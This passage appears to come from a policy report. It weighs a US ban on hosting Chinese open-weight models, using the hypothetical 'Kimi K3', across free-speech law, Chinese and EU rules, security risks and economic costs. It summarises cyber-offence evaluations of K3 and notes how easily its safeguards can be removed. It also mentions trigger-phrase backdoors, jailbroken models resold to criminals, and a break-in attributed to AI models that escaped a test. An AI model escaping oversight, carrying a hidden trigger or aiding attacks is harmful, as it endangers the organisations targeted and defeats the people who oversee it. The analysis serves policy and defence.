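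Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks people read too much into these cases. The judges protected source code because programmers read it. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. Weights are more like object code, because an engineer can't learn what a model does by reading its numbers, and people share weights mainly so that computers can run them. Courts can also restrict code that is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

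A hosting ban is easier to defend than the restrictions in the encryption cases, because it doesn't restrict publication. A researcher could still download the weights, study them, write about them and post a modified copy. The government would be forbidding a commercial activity, running the model for paying customers, so those cases offer little help to somebody who wants to sell that service.

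Courts have a standard test for laws that regulate conduct but incidentally restrict expression. It comes from the case of David O'Brien, who burned a draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. According to FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, such a law must fall within the government's powers, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than necessary. O'Brien lost because the government had punished him for destroying the card, not for his message.

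The hosts' best argument concerns the model's answers rather than its weights. People use K3 to write essays, learn history and draft political leaflets, and they have a right to do all of these. Rozenshtein concedes that limits on people's ability to use a model may violate users' rights, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody can read its machine code. He adds that most people don't need the weights, because they use models in the cloud. A hosting ban is therefore more worrying than limits on publishing weights, because it would cut off that cloud access.

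A foreign origin doesn't remove the protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. A ban that makes someone buy a $500,000 machine before using K3 is a much bigger obstacle than having to return a card. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models themselves have a strong claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, a ban would have to pass strict scrutiny. Laws rarely survive this test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and choose the narrowest means. Another Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, finds the free-speech case against California's SB 1047 "quite weak", though its writers disagree about whether the bill was a good idea.

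The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 helps both sides. The justices unanimously upheld the 2024 act. They assumed that it burdened speech but found that it passed intermediate scrutiny, a test close to O'Brien's. They said Congress didn't have to choose the least restrictive measure or deal with every similar app at once. A government defending a hosting ban would cite this reasoning if hosts argued that safety tests would be enough, or that the ban left private copies untouched.

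But the Court relied on one danger, that China could obtain personal data about 170 million American users through TikTok's owner, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow. When an American company runs K3 on its own machines, the customer's data goes to that company and none of it has to reach Moonshot. The Court's reasoning would justify a ban on Moonshot's own service, but a rule for American hosts doesn't cover that service. To defend a hosting ban, the government would need evidence of a different danger, such as a hidden backdoor or real help with weapons.

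The criteria for choosing which models to ban also affect whether the ban would survive in court. A list based on hacking or biological-weapons tests would target what the models can do. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a test that would also mark a model down for agreeing with a foreign adversary's ideology. Using that test would target what models say, which would give a challenger the best possible argument for strict scrutiny. Courts can also block a measure because of officials' motives. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing its rules cutting Anthropic off from federal work, and found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. The ruling was about retaliation and did not address weights or hosting, but a ban preceded by angry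 posts about a company's opinions would be hard to defend in court.

Courts have been more willing to allow disclosure requirements. California requires developers of AI services offered to the public to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI challenged the law. According to Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a federal judge found in March 2026 that the law probably doesn't violate the First Amendment, because it gives customers information about a commercial choice. Under the same reasoning, a requirement to disclose the use of Chinese models, which the administration discussed in November, would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

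No court seems to have decided whether the government can forbid a company to host a published model. Legal writers also haven't settled the simpler question of whether a model's weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls this unclear and recommends building protections into any licensing system either way. A statute would probably survive a court challenge if it covered only commercial serving, selected models by how dangerous tests showed them to be, and rested on published evidence. An emergency order against everyone who had downloaded a Chinese model would probably be struck down.

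### China already regulates at the point of serving

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are the closest existing example of control over serving models. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in China. The definition of a provider includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface, so it covers inference providers as well as chat apps. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt, so a Chinese bank may run an unapproved model for its staff.

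A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, and regulators have applied this requirement to public chatbots generally. The company tests its own model and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which runs its own checks. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company should have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and disclosure of commercial secrets, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers should be acceptable. A company whose product only calls a model that has already been through this process completes a simpler registration.

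By the end of 2024 the regulator had approved 302 services, and local offices had registered another 105 products built on approved models. A year later, the number of approved services had at least doubled.

Foreign models are at a disadvantage in China. Under the 2024 standard, companies that built a public service on another developer's model were supposed to use one that had already been filed. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not available in China, partly because their developers don't offer them there. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. Before the measures existed, officials had already told Tencent and Ant Group not to build ChatGPT into their platforms. Apple turned to Alibaba for the AI features of iPhones sold in China.

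The Chinese system is stricter than the hosting ban considered here. An American ban would list forbidden models and permit all others, whereas a Chinese provider needs approval before it can open. China also blocks foreign websites, which an American law probably couldn't do on the same scale. Even so, TechRadar found resellers openly offering Claude. The measures show that a government can run a system that separates public serving from private use, and that hundreds of companies will go through its approval process. They are weaker evidence of how well the separation keeps people from using a model they want, because China also uses many other controls.

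Beijing may also gain some control over who hosts Chinese models abroad. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export-control list. Effective immediately, Chinese companies must register before licensing any of these technologies to foreigners, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the list covers a model such as K3, a hosting agreement between Moonshot and an American cloud might need registration in China, which would give both governments power over the contract.

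### The European Union regulates the developer first

The EU's AI Act has no category for a company that hosts someone else's unmodified model. It assigns duties mainly to the developer, which it calls the provider of a general-purpose model, and to companies that sell or use AI systems, meaning finished products such as chat apps.

| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Can an authority order them to stop? |
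|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as Moonshot | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most capable models also risk testing, incident reports and security | Yes, the European Commission can |
| Company that retrains the model heavily | The same, for its own changes | Yes, the Commission can |
| Company that fine-tunes the model lightly | None as a model developer | Only through the product it sells |
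| Company that sells a product built on the model | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine; much more for high-risk uses such as hiring | Yes, national authorities can if the product presents a risk |
| Host that sells plain access to the model | None written specifically for it | Unclear |

The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and is therefore subject to the extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per active parameter per token of text. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion)). Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 very likely passed the threshold.

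Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the duties unless the model poses systemic risk. K3 probably wouldn't qualify either way, because the Commission said in guidelines from July 2025 that a licence isn't open-source under the act if some users must obtain a separate commercial licence.

Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a developer in their own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Light fine-tuning of the kind that produced Dolphin uses a tiny fraction of that amount, so a European host could remove a model's safeguards this way without taking on any of the developer's duties.

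Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, whatever country the model comes from. It can fine developers that refuse up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

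For an open-weight model, the power applies to the developer, not to the other companies that host it. Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans, but it can't recall the files that others have downloaded. The Commission could press Moonshot to end its agreements with large hosts in Europe, but that wouldn't affect a small host that had downloaded K3 without an agreement. A national authority might still act against that host if it sold a chat product that presented a risk. It is open to argument whether the authority could act if the host sold only API access to the model, because the act's rules on withdrawing products refer to AI systems, not models.

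A privacy order against a model's developer can leave other companies free to host the model. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order covered only DeepSeek's own service, so Italians could still download the weights or use the same model through any other company that ran it.

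## Which risks a hosting ban would reduce, and what it would cost

A hosting ban on Kimi K3 would cut off people who can't run the model themselves and don't look for a foreign host. The fifth premise of the case for a ban is that these are the people whose access matters. This is mostly true if the aim is to move American companies off Chinese models, partly true if the aim is to keep the model from amateur criminals, and false if the aim is to keep it from foreign governments.

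### Business dependence on Chinese models

American companies use AI models heavily and generally obey the law, and most would rather pay a host than run models on their own machines. A hosting ban meant to reduce their dependence on Chinese developers would therefore affect roughly the right users.

Dependence on Chinese open-weight models has grown quickly. According to Lawfare, they went from less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. A document from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build on Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) gives what looks like the same figure, but applies it only to startups that use open models, about 80 per cent of which depend on Chinese ones. If half of all startups use open models, about 40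 per cent of all startups depend on Chinese ones.

It's less clear how much harm this dependence could do. China can't withdraw weights that Americans have already downloaded, whereas it could stop selling them a machine part. It could block the release of new models, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes reports that Beijing was considering export controls on open-weight models. An American company would then have months to find a replacement, because its current model would still work while slowly falling behind. A hosting ban would force the same company to switch at once, unless the law gave it time.

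A ban would also leave some of the dependence in place. A company with several hundred programmers could buy a machine and keep using K3, though a startup probably couldn't. Cotton also wants foreign customers to build on American models, but an American hosting ban would give them no reason to.

Some companies already limit their exposure to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. A ban would disrupt the routine work, where depending on a Chinese model carries the least risk.

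### Data and hidden flaws

A customer who uses K3 through an American host doesn't have to send any data to Moonshot. If a government is worried about data, closing those hosts would be counterproductive, because some of their customers would switch to Moonshot's own service and send their data there.

A flaw hidden in the weights is a separate problem, because it would be present wherever the model runs. A developer might, for example, train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The main concern is users with something important to protect, such as a power company or a bank, because one bad answer could be enough to harm them. A hosting ban would still let these organisations run K3 themselves, which many could afford to do, but it would stop a student from using K3 to summarise a novel. The House committee chairmen's proposal to remove Chinese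 models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure fits this risk much better.

There is little public evidence that such flaws exist. When the chairmen opened their investigation in April, they said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's use of Chinese models threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Uren calls their November report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss a problem, but they might miss one in American models too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

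DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash. The first two precautions matter more, because the hash proves only that DoorDash has the file the developer published, which could itself be harmful.

A ban could lead more companies to download malware. Criminals have uploaded malware disguised as AI models to Hugging Face, as Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports. Companies that now buy access from a host would have to download models themselves, and some would choose a malicious file by mistake.

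### What open-weight models can do for a hacker

Someone who wants to misuse a model cares about whether it works and whether it refuses, not which country it comes from. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

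The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because there were fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

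In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested K3. The main test was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

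K3 did worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. On 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41.

The institutes concluded that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company if somebody first gets it into the network. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had deliberately left open. K3.1 Pro may do better than K3.

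The comparison with American models understates K3's value to a criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do, but the public versions have them on. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards, and anyone who has its weights can remove them anyway. A criminal may well prefer K3, though it is only mediocre at hacking, to a much better model that often refuses.

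### One answer or a thousand attacks

Some harms need a single good answer from a model, while others need many agents working for hours. The table shows what each kind of harm would take with K3. It assumes that a hacking agent reads and writes in the same proportions as the coding agents SemiAnalysis recorded, and that the machine can reuse 90 per cent of its earlier input. AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones.

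| Use of K3 | Price at a host | Time on eight B300s | Time on four Mac Studios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with a long answer | 9 cents | Under a minute | Under 4 minutes |
| One attempt on The Last Ones | $61 | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Ten attempts, of which K3 completed one | $610 | 6 hours | 1 week |
| A thousand attempts | $61,000 | 24 days | 2 years |

These figures are rough and probably overstate what the Macs can do, because the Macs run a compressed copy of K3 and slow down on long tasks. Even so, one slow machine is enough to answer a few dangerous questions, or for a patient attacker to go after one weak target.

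A host is more useful for a large campaign, because it can run a thousand attempts at once and finish in hours, before the victims have shared what they've seen. But the attacker doesn't strictly need a host here either. At Runpod's prices, renting 24 eight-chip machines for a day would cost about $41,000, less than the host would charge. The attacker would have to get those machines without arousing suspicion and then run them, which takes more skill than calling an API.

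### Amateurs

An amateur here is someone with little money and little technical skill, such as a teenager who wants to break into a school's computers. Amateurs depend on hosts more than any other group of dangerous users, because they won't buy a $64,000 cluster and most wouldn't know how to start K3 on a rented machine.

People who want to misuse a model may need only one answer from it, which they could get through a foreign host, a server rented for an evening or a friend who can run the model. A ban would mainly stop people who act on impulse and give up when the first website doesn't work, probably including a fair number of would-be hackers. It is less likely to stop someone who wants to make a biological virus, because that person already expects months of laboratory work and can spend an hour finding a host in another country.

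Amateurs can also use a weaker model than K3. If a model that runs on a gaming PC can do the same task, the ban does nothing to stop them, and for some tasks such a model may be available within a few months.

### Skilled criminals

Skilled criminals often need a lot of computing, but they don't always pay for it. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from spring 2026 in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it to run a team of AI agents, which stole thousands of passwords and other credentials from third parties in under six hours. Google's security researchers, who investigated the case, also found a server on which criminals managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services.

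Other attackers hijack GPUs. In April, Google's researchers found that intruders had taken over an organisation's cloud account just to switch on powerful GPUs at its expense, according to DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*. A hosting ban wouldn't affect such attackers, since they would load the weights themselves.

These attacks are becoming more automated. In September, Google had not yet seen criminals run a fully automated attack on a real target. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that by 16 November Google had found a system that discovers and exploits software flaws without a human directing each step. That system uses several AI models, and the security firm Acronis caught an operator directing more than ten against targets in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico. An operator who already uses that many models can probably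 replace one that becomes unavailable.

A ban would still make it a little harder for this group to use K3. They could no longer access it with a stolen key to an American host, and setting it up on stolen chips takes time and risks discovery. But the ban would only inconvenience criminals who can do that.

### States

Foreign governments don't need American hosts. China has the developers, and any government with a serious intelligence service can afford an eight-chip machine.

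Their hackers do sometimes use hosted models. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reports that Anthropic found a group using Claude at nearly every stage of its operations against Ukrainian targets. The group's methods reportedly resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence. Claude is a closed model, so banning K3 would have made no difference. Another spying group, which had attacked American hospitals, installed a model on the computers it had hacked. DCNews notes that this let the group avoid monitoring by commercial providers.

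### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei made the best-known argument against a ban in the July 2026 statement for Anthropic. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. That risk doesn't depend on whether American businesses use Chinese models. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army.

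Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He accepts that open-weight models may be riskier here than closed ones. But he argues that stopping American companies from using them would not reduce the danger, because those who cause harm are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He is therefore arguing against his company's apparent commercial interest, which makes his argument somewhat more credible. However, he favours other measures that would hold back Chinese competitors, such as tighter controls on chips and action against distillation.

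The objection works against a ban on *use* by businesses, because criminals lose nothing if DoorDash stops using K3. A ban on *serving* is different because hosts are legitimate American businesses that may have criminals among their customers. If a host obeys the ban and closes its K3 service, any criminals using it lose access too, even if they don't obey the law themselves. Mark MacCarthy made a similar point about bad actors and cloud companies.

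Some evidence suggests that criminals depend on legitimate companies. Google's researchers call the cost of good models and fast computing "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that some sellers on underground markets claimed to run their own models but relied on commercial platforms. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that criminals were passing off jailbroken public models as specially built hacking tools. If these sellers don't run their own models, their customers probably don't either.

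This evidence supports only half of the reply, because it shows that criminals like hosted models but not that they use hosted K3 or would give up without it. Much of it concerns closed models such as Gemini and Claude, which a ban on K3 would leave available. The cases of stolen chips and locally installed models show that some criminals can manage without a host.

Police and security firms that catch someone misusing an open-weight model could provide better evidence by recording whether it ran at a paid host, on a rented machine, on a stolen one or at home. If most cases involved paid American hosts, the reply to Amodei would be strong. If most involved private or stolen machines, Amodei would be right about serving as well as use. But investigators can't always tell which model was used or where it ran. When Hugging Face first reported its July break-in, in *Security incident disclosure*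 (2026), it didn't know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was a hosted model or an open one.

Hosts could also show what people do after they lose access by reporting whether customers banned for misuse came back under new names, moved elsewhere or stopped. For biology, researchers could give novices harmless laboratory problems and compare those who use full-quality K3 with those who use a compressed copy, a small model that runs at home, or a web search. If the small model helps nearly as much as K3, banning hosts from serving K3 would do little to reduce this risk.

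### Higher prices and less competition

The estimate that advocates of open models quote most often is that these models could save users $24.8 billion a year. Nagle and Yue (2025) reached it in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Using OpenRouter's traffic from the summer of 2025, they found the closed models for which a cheaper open model scored higher on benchmarks and calculated what customers would save by switching. They then scaled those savings to a worldwide market of about $35 billion.

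A hosting ban would cost far less than that, because users haven't made these savings. Nagle and Yue separately calculated a figure that fits a ban better. If open models had not existed, the people already using them would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025 for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good.

That figure is now too low. Open models had only about 20 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. At a 60 per cent share, a simple proportional adjustment gives roughly $1 billion to $3.7 billion, before allowing for market growth. But a ban on large Chinese models would leave smaller models and American open models available, and companies could still run the banned models privately. The true cost could therefore be above or below this range.

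Nagle and Yue also left out some costs, including the cost of switching models. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's view that a company that has built its systems around one model may find it expensive to switch. This makes the $24.8 billion of possible savings look too high, but it also raises the cost of a ban, since K3's users would have to switch. Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models.

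Competition may matter more than the direct savings. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, partly because many hosts compete to sell the same open model. Cheap open models probably also hold down the price of closed ones, although Nagle and Yue couldn't measure this. If they do, a ban would raise costs even for companies that have never used a Chinese model.

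Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices and reduced choice for Americans, while Chinese carmakers went on to dominate elsewhere. The comparison is useful for the effect abroad, which a domestic ban can't prevent. It is weaker on prices, because Americans could legally get around a hosting ban by downloading a model and running it themselves, but they have no similar way to avoid a tariff on cars.

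### Who signed the July letters

Two groups of companies publicly opposed restrictions in the week after K3's launch. Nearly 200 startups, among them the investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, sent letters to President Trump and other officials through the new Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they warned would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

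The second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more and wealthier signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They argue that open weights let organisations pay for expensive models only when they need them, avoid dependence on one supplier and keep control of their data. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibiting them. The letter defends open models in general and never mentions China. A government could agree with nearly all of it and still ban hosts from serving K3, if there were good American open models to replace K3.

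Almost everyone who signed has money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and that the coding company Replit wants cheaper models to build on. OpenAI sells closed models and might gain from a ban, but Forlini suggests that it fears a government that decides which models companies may offer. Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean also signed. They sell access to open models and would lose that business.

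The signatories may still be right about costs despite these interests, since startups know better than senators what they pay for tokens. But a prediction that hundreds of companies would fail needs more support than the companies' own word, particularly when many could switch to another cheap model.

Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei agreed with much of the larger letter but disputed its claim that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more. In biology, an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

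### What defenders would lose

The letter's signatories have a good example from computer security. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to work out from the log what the intruder had done, which meant sending real attack commands to a model. The commercial models it tried first, which were Anthropic's Opus and Fable according to Fortune (2026), blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

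Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to set up a capable model on their own infrastructure before they need one. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The case is a strong argument against banning private use of Chinese models, but a much weaker one against a hosting ban, which would still have allowed what Hugging Face did. The defenders who would lose out are those without suitable machines, such as a hospital with two computer technicians. They could rent one, but learning how during a break-in would be hard. One reader of Hugging Face's post replied that GLM-5.2 runs well enough for this work on four of Nvidia's small desktop computers, so preparing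 need not cost half a million dollars.

Another solution would be for closed developers to let verified defenders use their models with fewer restrictions. The more widely they did this, the less American security would depend on Chinese weights.

### What investigators would lose

If a ban pushed users off American hosts, investigators would lose some evidence of misuse. Anthropic could see what the group attacking Ukrainian targets was doing because the group used Claude. ITPro reports that Google disabled assets belonging to two hacking groups that had used Gemini to research their targets.

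This loss may be small, because the hosts of open-weight models may not be monitoring for misuse. The joint evaluation of K3 came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so the institutes presumably tested K3 on machines that Moonshot controlled or had approved. Nothing blocked their attempts to develop attacks, though they were authorised testers and Moonshot may have treated them differently from ordinary customers. If hosts generally neither filter requests nor check who is making them, investigators would lose little from a ban.

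### Making hosts screen their users

A government could require hosts to start checking for misuse. Clark observes in *Import AI 465* that most ideas for AI policy assume a small number of companies that can filter requests and check their customers, which no longer holds once weights are published. A host restores some of that control, at least over the people who use it. The law could let American companies serve K3 only if they verify customers, refuse the most dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and keep records for investigators.

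Screening should work best against large attacks. A thousand attempts on a network like The Last Ones would use about 100 billion tokens and cost $61,000, so a host would have many chances to notice the attack. The host could also limit new customers to a small number of agents until it knew more about them, which would hardly affect the honest ones.

An attacker can still split the work among many accounts. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even at that peak, each account averaged fewer than 860 exchanges a day, about as many as 13 typical coding-agent sessions would produce, so each could have passed for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the operators only after they had collected more than 151 million exchanges. Hosts would need to share information about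 suspicious customers, because the next attacker could spread 3,500 accounts over 20 companies.

Single questions are harder to filter, because the filter has only one chance to recognise a dangerous request and the person asking may claim to be a student or a vaccine researcher. A strict filter would refuse many honest people, as Hugging Face discovered. A ban works better here, since a host that doesn't serve K3 can't use it to answer a dangerous request. But this matters only if K3 can provide information useful to an attacker that the models still on sale, or the ones that run at home, can't.

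Screening wouldn't reduce dependence on Chinese developers, and would make that dependence more acceptable. It also couldn't find a hidden flaw in the weights. It would keep customers' data with American companies and preserve most of the savings and competition, although the checks would cost money and the smallest hosts might leave the market. Hosts that promise to keep no copies of prompts would have to weaken that promise or do all their checking as requests come in.

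The duty would have to apply to every American host, or customers with something to hide would move to the host that scrutinized them least. To check whether hosts were complying, regulators could open accounts under false names, send each host requests it should refuse, and publish how many it fulfilled.
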